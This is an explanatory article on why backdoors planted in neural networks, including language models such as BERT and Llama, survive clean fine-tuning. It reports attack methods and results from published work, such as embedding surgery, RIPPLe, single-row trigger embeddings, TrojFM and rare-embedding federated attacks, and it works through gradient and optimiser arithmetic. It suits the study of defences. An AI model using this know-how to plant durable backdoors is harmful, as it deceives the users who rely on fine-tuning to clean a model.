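# Backdoors in Parameters That Clean Fine-Tuning Barely Changes

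## What is a backdoor, and why do people expect clean fine-tuning to remove it?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model behave as an attacker has chosen when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. A trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels or a noise pattern in a recording. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan. Ordinary testing seldom reveals the rule because the test data don't contain the trigger. Many users therefore rely on clean fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own trigger-free data, and expect this to remove any backdoor. This sometimes works, depending largely on which parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) hold the rule and whether training on clean data changes them.

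An attacker can train a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, to label any review negative when it contains a meaningless two-letter string. The classifier labels "A warm, funny film" positive, but labels it negative if the string is inserted in the middle. Almost nobody types the string by accident, so the classifier's owner is unlikely to notice. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) demonstrated the reverse in BERT, a language model then in wide use. Adding one meaningless word to a scathing review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. Triggers can also be real words, and the names of five technology companies worked on every review tested.

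### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Studies of text classification often report the label flip rate (LFR) instead, which counts only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class. For the classifier above, the LFR is the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative once they contain the string. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants it to stay high because a user will reject an inaccurate model.

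When Kurita and colleagues put their trigger words into reviews, a BERT classifier with no backdoor still mislabelled 4.2% of them. An LFR of 4% after fine-tuning would therefore mean that the backdoor had gone. The definition of ASR also varies. For backdoors that only have to cause mistakes of any kind, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) computed it as one minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it.

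Persistence is how well a backdoor survives later training. It is often measured as the ASR after that training divided by the ASR before it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted an ordinary backdoor in a large language model and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. The ASR fell from 100% to 70%, a persistence of 70%. The ratio doesn't show the starting level, so a backdoor that works 40% of the time both before and after has a persistence of 100%.

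All these figures measure behaviour, which can change while much of the backdoor stays in the parameters. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took image classifiers whose ASR had been lowered by several defences. They trained these classifiers for a few epochs (passes through the data) on a set with a small number of poisoned examples, and in most cases the ASR climbed back above 80%. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training.

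### Who controls what

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most users start from one that somebody else has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described two ways an attacker can exploit this. A user may hire an outside party to do the training, or may download a finished model and adapt it to a new task. The second is the supply-chain setting that matters for fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository for such models at the time. They found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a file. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match the file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. The setting is still current. Zhu and colleagues, for example, assume a user who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face.

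Before release, the attacker controls the training data and procedure and can set individual parameters by hand, but the model must keep a standard architecture and good clean accuracy. After release, the user chooses the fine-tuning data, how long and how fast to train, and which parts of the model to update. The attacker can't control these choices but can guess at them. Kurita and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has the dataset the user will train on, which is plausible when it is a public benchmark, from one who has only similar data from another domain.

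The user knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, and may not suspect anything. Cui and colleagues model users who fine-tune first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targets, which is the worst case for the attacker, and then on tasks from unrelated domains. These users also lack a trusted copy of the model from before the tampering. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, described this problem with a term from hardware security, where the buyer has no "golden" chip to compare against.

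Suppose a trustworthy developer publishes a base model, and a third party fine-tunes it, plants a backdoor in the process and publishes the result. Anyone can then download the original and subtract its parameters from those of the suspect model. This weight difference contains the attacker's changes, mixed with those from legitimate fine-tuning. If the attacker trained the base model, there is no trusted original to subtract, so defences that need one cannot be used.

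### The parts of a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. In the image networks that early backdoor research studied, the most common activation function is the ReLU, which outputs zero if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. Liu and colleagues, in *Fine-Pruning*, call a unit active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. In practice, a unit whose output is nearly zero on all clean inputs also counts as dormant.

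Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the first layer, an embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. After the last layer, a second table has a row for each token the model can produce, though some models use a single table for both purposes. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that training updates an input row only when its token occurs in the data, but they found that the output rows of absent tokens keep changing.

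Training works by small corrections. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Each parameter then takes a step against its gradient:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the user sets. In this plain form of gradient descent, a parameter whose gradient is zero does not change, no matter how high the learning rate is.

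Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from the parameters of the received model. The user may update all of them, freeze some layers and train the rest, or leave the original parameters unchanged and train small added components called adapters. According to Gu and colleagues, users of image models commonly kept the layers that detect shapes and retrained only the last few.

A trigger's pathway is all the parameters through which it changes the output, from its embedding row or the first unit that detects it to the last layer. A change anywhere along the pathway may break the backdoor, so one unchanged parameter does not guarantee that the backdoor survives.

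### Catastrophic forgetting

People expect clean fine-tuning to remove a backdoor because a neural network that learns one task and then trains only on another tends to forget the first, often abruptly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute this well-known problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to changes in weights that the old task depends on as the network learns the new one. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then on the same digits shuffled in another way. With ordinary gradient descent, the network got worse at the first task the longer it trained on the second.

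Most research treats a model's forgetting of old tasks as a defect, but someone with a suspect model might hope to use it to remove a backdoor, with the backdoor as the old task and their clean data as the new one. A survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), gives the usual reasoning that the clean data lack the trigger, so the model may eventually forget the backdoor as its parameters change. *Neural Trojans* was an early test of this idea. Liu and colleagues trained ten small digit classifiers to give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice whenever they saw a "4" in a printed font instead of handwriting. The trigger worked 99.2% of the time. Retraining on 12,000 clean images, a fifth of the original training set, reduced that to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

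There is also a proof for an idealised case, in which the loss is strongly convex. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) shows that enough clean fine-tuning then brings a poisoned model arbitrarily close to the model that clean data alone would have produced. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and a slope everywhere else. If a parameter doesn't affect the model's outputs on clean data, the clean loss is flat in that direction and so isn't strongly convex. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where one would most expect a backdoor to last.

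*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tested a setting in which the user builds a classifier on top of a downloaded encoder, a model that turns inputs into general-purpose features. Fine-tuning the whole model removed backdoors within a few epochs. In a second setting, based on transfer learning, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes failed, and the researchers had to devise a stronger version.

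There has been evidence that backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning for as long as people have expected it to remove them. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a classifier of American traffic signs and then retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish ones. The trigger still cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while it lowered the accuracy of a network trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) gives one reason why fine-tuning may fail: a well-trained model with a backdoor already gets nearly all clean examples right, so its loss on them is small, and further training on the same task barely changes the weights. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives another. In its experiments, up to ten epochs of clean fine-tuning did not weaken a backdoor in a language model, which the paper attributes to the trigger instruction being very unlike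 anything in the user's data.

Both explanations fit the mechanism that Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, in which a model forgets an old task when training on a new one changes weights that the old task needs. The two tasks may not need the same weights. In their digit experiments, the more the tasks differed, the less they shared weights in the early layers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also prevented forgetting by slowing learning on the weights that mattered most for the old task. A backdoor whose weights get little gradient from clean data would be protected in much the same way, without anyone intervening. Zhu and colleagues, working on defenses, reach the compatible conclusion that training can erase a backdoor completely only if its examples resemble the triggered inputs, whereas clean examples contain no trigger.

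Three kinds of parameter are most likely to change little or not at all during clean fine-tuning. The input embedding row of a rare token gets no gradient from text in which the token never occurs. The weights that feed a dormant unit get little or no gradient from inputs that leave the unit at zero. Early layers, those nearest the input, may change only slightly, and layers the user freezes do not change at all.

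### Two meanings of "gradient starvation"

Here, gradient starvation means that a parameter gets little or no gradient from clean data. The term has an older, better established meaning. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of training pictures. The network learned little besides brightness, so it classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right.

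Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Gradient Starvation*. In their simplified model of a network, feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ\* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in the training data and *z*ⱼ\* is the network's response to feature *j* once training has finished. The stronger the one feature, the less the network ends up using the other. The cause is that examples which the network already gets right on the strength of feature *i* stop producing much gradient, so too little remains to learn feature *j*.

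The older sense of starvation describes a feature that never properly forms because a rival feature formed first. In the sense used here, the parameter already holds the attacker's rule, and clean data barely changes it whether or not a rival exists. The two senses are easy to confuse. Tachet des Combes and colleagues even observe that a ReLU unit that is inactive when training begins receives no updates, but they do not call that starvation. Papers on backdoors more often use the terms dormancy, forgetting and persistence.

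## When does clean data leave a parameter unchanged?

Under plain gradient descent, a parameter with zero gradient does not move, and the chain rule of calculus shows when that happens. Take a weight *w* that carries a signal *x* into a unit with total input *z* and activation function φ. For one training example, the gradient of the loss *L* is

∂*L*/∂*w* = *x* · φ′(*z*) · *e*

Here φ′(*z*) is the slope of the activation function at *z*, and *e* is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. If any factor is zero, the product is zero.

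The gradient for a batch is the average of its examples' gradients. Positive and negative gradients may cancel in one batch but will rarely cancel in the next, so the parameter still changes. It stays the same only if the product is zero on every clean example, and then batch size and data order make no difference. The cases below are deductions from this formula, and only experiments can show how often real backdoors meet the conditions.

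### Where the gradient is exactly zero

*AF-Muon* (2026), a paper about an optimiser, writes the gradient from a language model's embedding lookup as a sum with one term per token position. Each term goes to the row of the token at that position, so the row of a token that never occurs gets no gradient from the lookup. If a strange trigger word splits into common tokens, training on ordinary text still changes their rows, even if the word itself never appears.

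A ReLU unit gets no gradient from clean data if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is negative on every clean input. The ReLU's slope is then zero, so no gradient reaches the incoming weights or the bias. The unit's output is also zero, so the outgoing weights get no gradient either. Liu and colleagues used this argument in *Fine-Pruning* to explain why fine-tuning alone could leave a backdoor in place. Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so these weights get no gradient only if the unit is off at every position of every clean image.

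These zeros are exact only if the activation function has a flat part. Many newer language models use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies *z* by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with *z*. At *z* = −2, where a ReLU is off, SiLU outputs −0.24 and has a slope of −0.09. A SiLU unit is nearly dormant only when *z* is far more negative, such as at *z* = −20, where the output and the slope are both about −4 × 10⁻⁸.

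Frozen parameters also stay unchanged, but not because of the data. Even a dataset full of correctly labelled triggers would not change a frozen parameter, however heavily the loss depends on it. According to the *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* documentation for the software library PyTorch, the optimiser skips a parameter that has no gradient, such as a frozen one, but still carries out a step for one whose gradient is zero. An unseen token's row has a zero gradient but belongs to a table that is being trained, so the optimiser can still change it in ways that don't depend on the gradient.

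Finally, some models pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the model uses those with the highest scores. If no clean token reaches an expert, its weights don't affect the clean loss and get no gradient from that loss. An attacker could hide a backdoor in that expert, but clean fine-tuning might change the router so that it stops sending the trigger there. Many routers convert the scores of all the experts into shares that add up to one before the model picks the highest. The shares of the chosen experts then depend on the other experts' scores, so clean training also adjusts the unused expert's scores. Developers also commonly train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts, which makes an unused expert unlikely.

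A gate that multiplies a branch by zero has a similar weakness. It blocks the gradient to the branch, but the gate's own parameters still receive a gradient unless the gate function is flat at that point.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews negative when they contain a trigger. A ReLU unit in the classifier receives a feature *t*, which is 1 if the review contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The unit has a trigger weight of 4, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of 5. Its output feeds the logit of the target class, "negative". A logit is a class's raw score, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These numbers are illustrative.

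contribution to the target logit = 5 × max(0, 4*t* − 2)

Without the trigger, the total is −2, so the unit outputs 0 and the target logit doesn't change. With the trigger, the total is 2 and the unit adds 10 to the target logit.

Suppose the logit for "positive" leads by 6 on a positive review. Adding the trigger puts "negative" ahead by 4, so the model gives "negative" a probability of 98%. The table compares the gradients from the clean review with those from the same review when it contains the trigger but is still correctly labeled "positive".

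| Parameter | Value | Gradient, clean review | Gradient, triggered review with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger weight | 4 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Bias | −2 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Outgoing weight | 5 | 0 | 1.96 |

One step on the triggered review, at a learning rate of 0.01, would cut the unit's contribution from 10 to about 9.5. A few dozen such examples would seriously weaken the backdoor, but clean examples do not change the three weights at all, however many are used.

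The backdoor can still fail, because the trigger adds only 10 to the target logit. It flips a review only if the competing logit leads by less than 10. If clean training raises the competing logit by more than 10 and leaves the target logit unchanged, the trigger no longer flips any review that the model labels correctly without it. For the review above, a rise of more than 4 is enough.

Such a rise is slow under plain gradient descent, because the gradient shrinks as the lead grows. If training adjusted the two logits directly, raising the lead from 6 to 10 would take about 50 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 6. In a real network, the logits depend on many shared weights and can move faster, especially if the user trains on a new task.

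Fine-tuning on clean data can also break the backdoor by changing the earlier layers, which compute *t*. If the trigger then produces a *t* of 0.4 instead of 1, the total is −0.4 and the unit stays off. The earlier layers might also change so that some ordinary phrase produces a *t* of 0.6. The unit would then add 2 to the target logit on clean reviews that contain the phrase, and its weights would start to get a gradient. So even if a unit is off on all clean data when fine-tuning begins, its weights can still change later.

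### When the clean loss is already small

A well-trained model produces small gradients even where none of the zeros above applies. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient at each logit is

*p* − *y*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the class, and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On the clean review with a lead of 6, the model gives "positive" a probability of 99.75%, so the gradient at each logit is only 0.0025 in size. Every gradient further back in the network contains this factor. Plain gradient descent would therefore take steps on this review about 200 times smaller than on one where the two logits were equal.

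*Selective Amnesia* describes this effect, which slows the change in every parameter that training would otherwise update, whether or not the trigger depends on it. The effect weakens as soon as the user trains on data that the model gets wrong, such as a new task with new labels. The gradient never reaches exactly zero, because softmax probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 when the logits are finite.

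In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported results that suggest both effects matter. They fine-tuned backdoored BERT sentiment classifiers on a small clean dataset, and triggers made of rare words still worked almost every time. Their explanation is that the dataset may contain only common words, which would leave the trigger's embedding poorly tuned. But in the same experiments, trigger sentences without rare words also kept an attack success rate of 100%. A missing gradient in an embedding row can't explain those cases, though small gradients everywhere or the small amount of training could.

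### Adam can turn a small gradient into a full-sized step

Most users fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimiser to keep two running averages for each parameter. One, *m*, averages recent gradients, and the other, *v*, averages their squares. Apart from a correction that matters mainly early in training, the update is

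step = learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba point out that if all gradients become a thousand times smaller, *m* and √*v* shrink by the same factor and the step hardly changes. A model with a very small clean loss can therefore change much more under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

If a parameter's gradient is *g* at every step, the formula gives a step of *g* / (*g* + ε) times the learning rate. The step is 99% of the learning rate when *g* is 10⁻⁶, 50% at 10⁻⁸, 1% at 10⁻¹⁰, and zero when *g* is exactly zero. A parameter with a tiny gradient can therefore move almost as fast as any other.

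The gradient also has to be steady to move a parameter far. If its sign keeps changing from batch to batch, the positive and negative values cancel in *m* but not in *v*, and the steps become small. Kingma and Ba expect this to happen as a model approaches an optimum. If a backdoored model already does well on clean data, its parameters may therefore fluctuate without changing much overall.

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a typical value for fine-tuning, 10,000 full-sized steps in one direction move a parameter by 0.2. Suppose the unit in the worked example were only nearly dormant, and all three of its parameters moved by 0.2 in the direction that weakens the backdoor most. Its contribution would fall from 10 to about 7.7, so the trigger would still flip the review with a lead of 6 but not one with a lead of 8.

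Adam also responds strongly to rare gradients. When a parameter gets its first gradient after a long run of zeros, *v* has not had time to build up. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, their formula then gives a step of up to 3.2 times the learning rate. The average *m* fades gradually, so the parameter keeps moving over the following steps. The total movement is about 32 times the learning rate. One appearance of the trigger token late in a long fine-tuning run can therefore move its embedding row noticeably more than a single ordinary step would.

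*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this leftover motion in an unusual failure that occurred while training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an open language model, on Telugu text. Some Telugu tokens had embedding rows very close to zero, which can produce enormous gradients in this type of model. Training software usually limits the overall size of the gradients by dividing them all by the same number. Here that number overflowed to infinity, so the division set every gradient in the batch to zero.

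This happened on about 20% of the steps. The model's other weights still moved on those steps because of weight decay and the running averages of their earlier gradients. But a near-zero row whose token had just appeared for the first time had no earlier gradients, so only weight decay changed it, even though the data contained its token. Liu and colleagues found no such tokens in the samples of English web text, code and mathematics they checked.

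If a parameter's gradient is zero at every step of a fine-tuning run, Adam doesn't change the parameter. Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient start at zero and stay there, so each update is 0 / (0 + ε) = 0.

### Weight decay needs no gradient

Many users add weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which applies this decay separately from the gradient step, so a parameter with zero gradient still shrinks.

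By how much depends on a convention. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, each step multiplies a parameter by

1 − learning rate × decay

With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies the parameter by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷. The parameter shrinks by about 0.2% over 10,000 steps and would take about 3.5 million steps to halve. The original paper's formula does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so the same setting of 0.01 would halve a parameter in about 70 steps. Comparing decay values across papers therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

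In the worked example, 10,000 steps of PyTorch's weight decay would reduce the unit's contribution from 10 to 9.96. The trigger would keep flipping the review with a lead of 6 for about 1.3 million steps, far longer than an ordinary fine-tuning run. Users often lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay further.

An older form of weight decay has a very different effect on parameters that get no gradient from clean data. It adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, so Adam rescales the decay along with the rest of the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that this method shrinks weights with large gradients relatively little. So it should shrink parameters with no gradient from the data relatively more. Their only gradient comes from the penalty, and because that gradient is steady, Adam enlarges it to nearly a full-sized step even though it is small.

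If an embedding row of length 1 is spread evenly over 2,500 numbers, each number is about 0.02 in size. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 full-sized steps would bring each one to zero. The steps shrink as the numbers approach zero, but the older method would still erase most of an unseen token's row within a few thousand steps. AdamW, with the same learning rate and decay, would take millions. This calculation suggests that a backdoor in such a row could survive fine-tuning with AdamW but not with the older method, even on the same clean data.

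Weight decay shortens a row without changing its direction, and many language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first layer processes it. In those models, a row that has lost half its length still gives the first layer almost the same input.

### How far do the rows of unseen tokens drift?

The clearest measurements come from pretraining. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but were rare or absent in its training text. They explain that when a model has separate input and output embedding tables, only weight decay changes an absent token's input row, shrinking it towards zero. Without decay, the row stays at its initial value. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the length of a token's input row closely tracked the token's frequency in that data over ten orders of magnitude.

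Liu and colleagues checked the arithmetic on OLMoE, a related model. They found 251 input rows with almost no length, and none of their tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training text. Of these rows, 250 had lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², while the rows of tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. Weight decay alone would shrink rows by this much over OLMoE's training schedule. The narrow range is good evidence that nothing else had changed these rows.

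The learning rate times the weight decay, summed over all steps, was about 26 in OLMoE's pretraining but is only 0.002 in the fine-tuning example above. This is why a row that nearly vanishes in pretraining would hardly change in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also observed that fine-tuned models inherit near-zero rows from their base models.

Shared tables behave differently. GPT-2, BERT and Gemma use one table for both input and output, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), while separate tables are now more common in models with billions of parameters. To predict the next token, a model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using every row of the output table. For a token that never occurs, the gradient of its row is

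sum over positions of *p* · *h*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token at that position, and *h* is the vector that the last layer produces there. Since *p* is never exactly zero, the row generally gets some gradient, although the terms can cancel in individual entries. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) had already noted that a shared table changes in every row at every step.

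Adam can turn these tiny gradients into much larger updates. Liu and colleagues put the probability of the near-zero tokens they studied at around 10⁻⁷. If the entries of *h* are around 1 in size, the gradient is also around 10⁻⁷, ten times larger than ε. With a steady gradient of that size, Adam takes 91% of a full step. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 such steps would move an entry by 0.018, almost all of the 0.02 in the example above. Real gradients fluctuate, so this is an upper estimate. But part of the gradient should be steady, because according to Land and Bartolo, all untrained tokens experience similar updates, away from the model's average output vector.

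The survey by Liu and colleagues shows how much difference sharing one table between input and output makes over a full pretraining run. They examined 291 published language models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows are nearly zero. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output tables, and in none of the 101 models with a shared table.

A shared table changes in this way only if the fine-tuning task involves predicting tokens. A BERT sentiment classifier's output layer computes one logit per label rather than probabilities over the vocabulary, so the embedding table gets gradients only through the input lookup. The row of a trigger token that never appears in the fine-tuning data therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero, even though BERT shared its table during pretraining. If the user instead fine-tunes a model with a shared table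 to generate text, the trigger token's row gets a small gradient at nearly every step.

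## Why do backdoors in rare-word embeddings survive?

A rare word makes a convenient trigger because clean text seldom contains it, so the user's training gives its embedding row little or no gradient. Kurita and colleagues based their 2020 attack on this observation. Because the trigger also depends on parameters that the user's training does change, they combined "embedding surgery" on the row with a modified training loss, called RIPPLe, for the rest of the model.

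### Embedding surgery and RIPPLe

Embedding surgery gives the trigger word an embedding row that the model already associates with the target class. If the target is "positive", the attacker fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on clean reviews and finds the ten words that best indicate a positive review, such as "great" and "excellent". The attacker then replaces the trigger's row with the average of those words' rows, so the model processes the trigger as if it were a strongly positive word.

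RIPPLe deals with the conflict between the attacker's training and the user's. The attacker needs a low poisoning loss, which measures how often triggered inputs miss the target class, after the user has fine-tuned the model. For one small step of the user's training,

change in poisoning loss ≈ −learning rate × (*a* · *u*)

Here *a* is the gradient of the attacker's poisoning loss, *u* is the gradient of the user's clean loss, and *a* · *u* is the sum of their products over all parameters. If the sum is negative, the user's step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor. RIPPLe therefore penalises negative values:

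training loss = poisoning loss + λ × max(0, −*a* · *u*)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker without the user's data estimates *u* from a similar dataset.

The embedding row of a word absent from the clean data has no clean gradient, so it adds nothing to *a* · *u*, and any conflict the penalty measures comes from other parameters. The penalty can still change that row during the attacker's training, because the row's values affect the attacker's gradients for those other parameters. The penalty accounts for only one small fine-tuning step, so it can't guarantee that the backdoor will survive a long run or one with a high learning rate.

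Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on BERT in three tasks: film-review sentiment, toxicity detection and spam detection. Because the texts differed in length, they inserted one trigger word into each film review, three into each toxicity-detection text and 30 into each e-mail.

In plain poisoning, the attacker trains the model on triggered examples with the target label. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, this was often enough for the backdoor to survive in sentiment classifiers. The label flip rate (LFR) after clean fine-tuning was 100% when the attacker had the user's dataset or reviews from Yelp or Amazon. With reviews from IMDb it was 14.5%, and RIPPLe raised it to 99.8%.

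Surgery helped more in toxicity detection. When the attacker had data from another source, plain poisoning flipped 74% to 80% of toxic texts, RIPPLe 80% to 87%, and RIPPLe with surgery 97% to 100%. Spam detection was harder to attack. Even when the attacker had the user's dataset, RIPPLe alone flipped 0.4% of spam messages, no more than in a clean model, while RIPPLe with surgery flipped 57.8%. Plain poisoning flipped 97.1% but ruined the filter's performance on clean messages. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam in these messages are so strong that a trigger can't easily outweigh them.

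Faster fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. Raising only the learning rate, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, cut the combined attack's LFR on sentiment from 100% to 65%. Reducing only the batch size, from 32 to 8, left it at 99.7%. The table shows the LFR on sentiment when the user made both changes, with a column for each type of data the attacker used.

| Attack | User's dataset | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
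| Plain poisoning | 39.5% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
| RIPPLe | 50.5% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| Surgery only | 38.6% | 30.1% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| Surgery and plain poisoning | 50.7% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 57.2% |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% | 35.3% |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe | 63.1% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

A model with no backdoor had an LFR of 6.3%. Surgery alone flipped about a third of negative reviews whatever data the attacker had, which gives a rough measure of the row's own effect. Adding surgery before RIPPLe raised the LFR by 13 to 46 points. Surgery after RIPPLe worked about as well as surgery alone, presumably because RIPPLe had fitted the other parameters to the old row.

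The lack of a gradient in the trigger words' embedding rows can't explain the effect of the learning rate. If those words never occurred in the user's data, neither run changed their rows, so the faster run must have damaged the backdoor somewhere after the embeddings. Some trigger words may have occurred occasionally, because Kurita and colleagues chose words that were rare in a large collection of books and did not require them to be absent from the user's data. In XLNet, another language model of the time, the combined attack had an LFR of only 28% to 40% under the faster settings, compared with 13% for a clean model.

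### Changing a single row

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, reduced the attack to changing one embedding row. They froze everything in a working BERT classifier except the trigger's row, then used gradient descent to find values that made the classifier assign sentences containing the trigger to the target class. After each step they rescaled the row to its original length to make it less conspicuous. Even when they used 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text with the trigger inserted, instead of reviews, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.6% to 100% on three sentiment datasets.

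When a text doesn't contain the trigger, the classifier never looks up the embedding row that the attacker changed, so its output is exactly the same as the original model's. If the user's data don't contain the trigger, clean fine-tuning changes every other parameter just as it would have in the original model, given the same random seed, and leaves the attacker's row unchanged apart from weight decay. Whether the backdoor survives then depends only on whether that row, which the attacker fitted to the model before fine-tuning, still works afterward.

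Backdoors in rare-word embeddings survived clean fine-tuning in tests by Yang and colleagues. They attacked models using one of two film-review datasets, SST-2 or IMDb, then fine-tuned them for three epochs on clean data from the same dataset or the other one. The attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was between 98.3% and 100% in all four combinations. Plain poisoning of the whole model also kept an ASR of at least 94% in three of them, but its ASR fell to 34.6% when the attacker used SST-2, which has short sentences, and the user fine-tuned on IMDb's much longer reviews.

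These conditions favoured the attacker because both datasets have the same two labels. An embedding row that pushes the model towards "positive" keeps working as long as the later layers still separate positive from negative, and training on more film reviews preserves that separation. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task would be a harder test of whether the backdoor survives.

In *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to much larger models without targeting a particular task. They trained only the embedding rows of the trigger word's tokens, about 0.00002% of the parameters of Llama-3-8B. This made the model's internal output at the last token nearly the same for all triggered inputs, and different from its output for the same inputs without the trigger. The model then tends to give the same answer to every triggered input, although the attacker can't choose that answer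 in advance.

Nie and colleagues measured an ASR of 93.5% on film reviews and 98.3% on news topics in Llama-3-8B, but without any fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned three larger models on clean data, the ASR on film reviews fell from 91.5% to 90.9% in Llama-2-70B, from 86.4% to 84.5% in Llama-3-70B and from 89.3% to 84.1% in Mistral-8×22B, so 94% to 99% of the original ASR remained. These percentages overstate how well the backdoors survived, because ASR here means the share of triggered inputs that end up in the most common class. A model with no backdoor would score about 50% on a task with two balanced classes.

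These triggers weren't rare words either. Nie and colleagues chose mostly adverbs that fit naturally into a sentence, so clean text could well contain them and produce gradients for their embedding rows. The results suggest that a change to very few parameters can survive fine-tuning, but don't show that rarity is the reason.

### Many clients training one model

In federated learning, many clients train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages to update the model. An attacker who controls one client therefore has to plant a backdoor that survives clean training by all the other clients.

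*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) showed that the embedding row of a rare word is a good place to store a backdoor. Honest clients' data seldom contains the word, so the changes they return for its row are close to zero. If the server takes a plain average over ten clients in a round, it keeps about a tenth of the attacker's change to the row, and later clean training reverses almost none of it.

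The experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 100 clients, ten of them active in each round. In the news-topic task, the attacker controlled one client, which took part about once every ten rounds. After 50 rounds, the trigger worked on 77% to 91% of news articles, depending on how unevenly the topics were spread among the clients. In the film-review sentiment task, the attacker took part half as often, but training lasted 100 rounds, and the trigger worked on 93% to 98% of reviews.

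The backdoor still weakened between the attacker's turns because honest clients kept changing the rest of the model. Yoo and Kwak countered this with gradient ensembling, in which the attacker averages the row's gradient over several versions of the model, including ones received in earlier rounds. The row then works with a wider range of values for the other parameters. Ensembling raised the final success rate in all five settings, by 1 to 10 points. This gain supports the conclusion from the single-row attack that changes elsewhere in the model are the main danger to a row that clean data don't reach.

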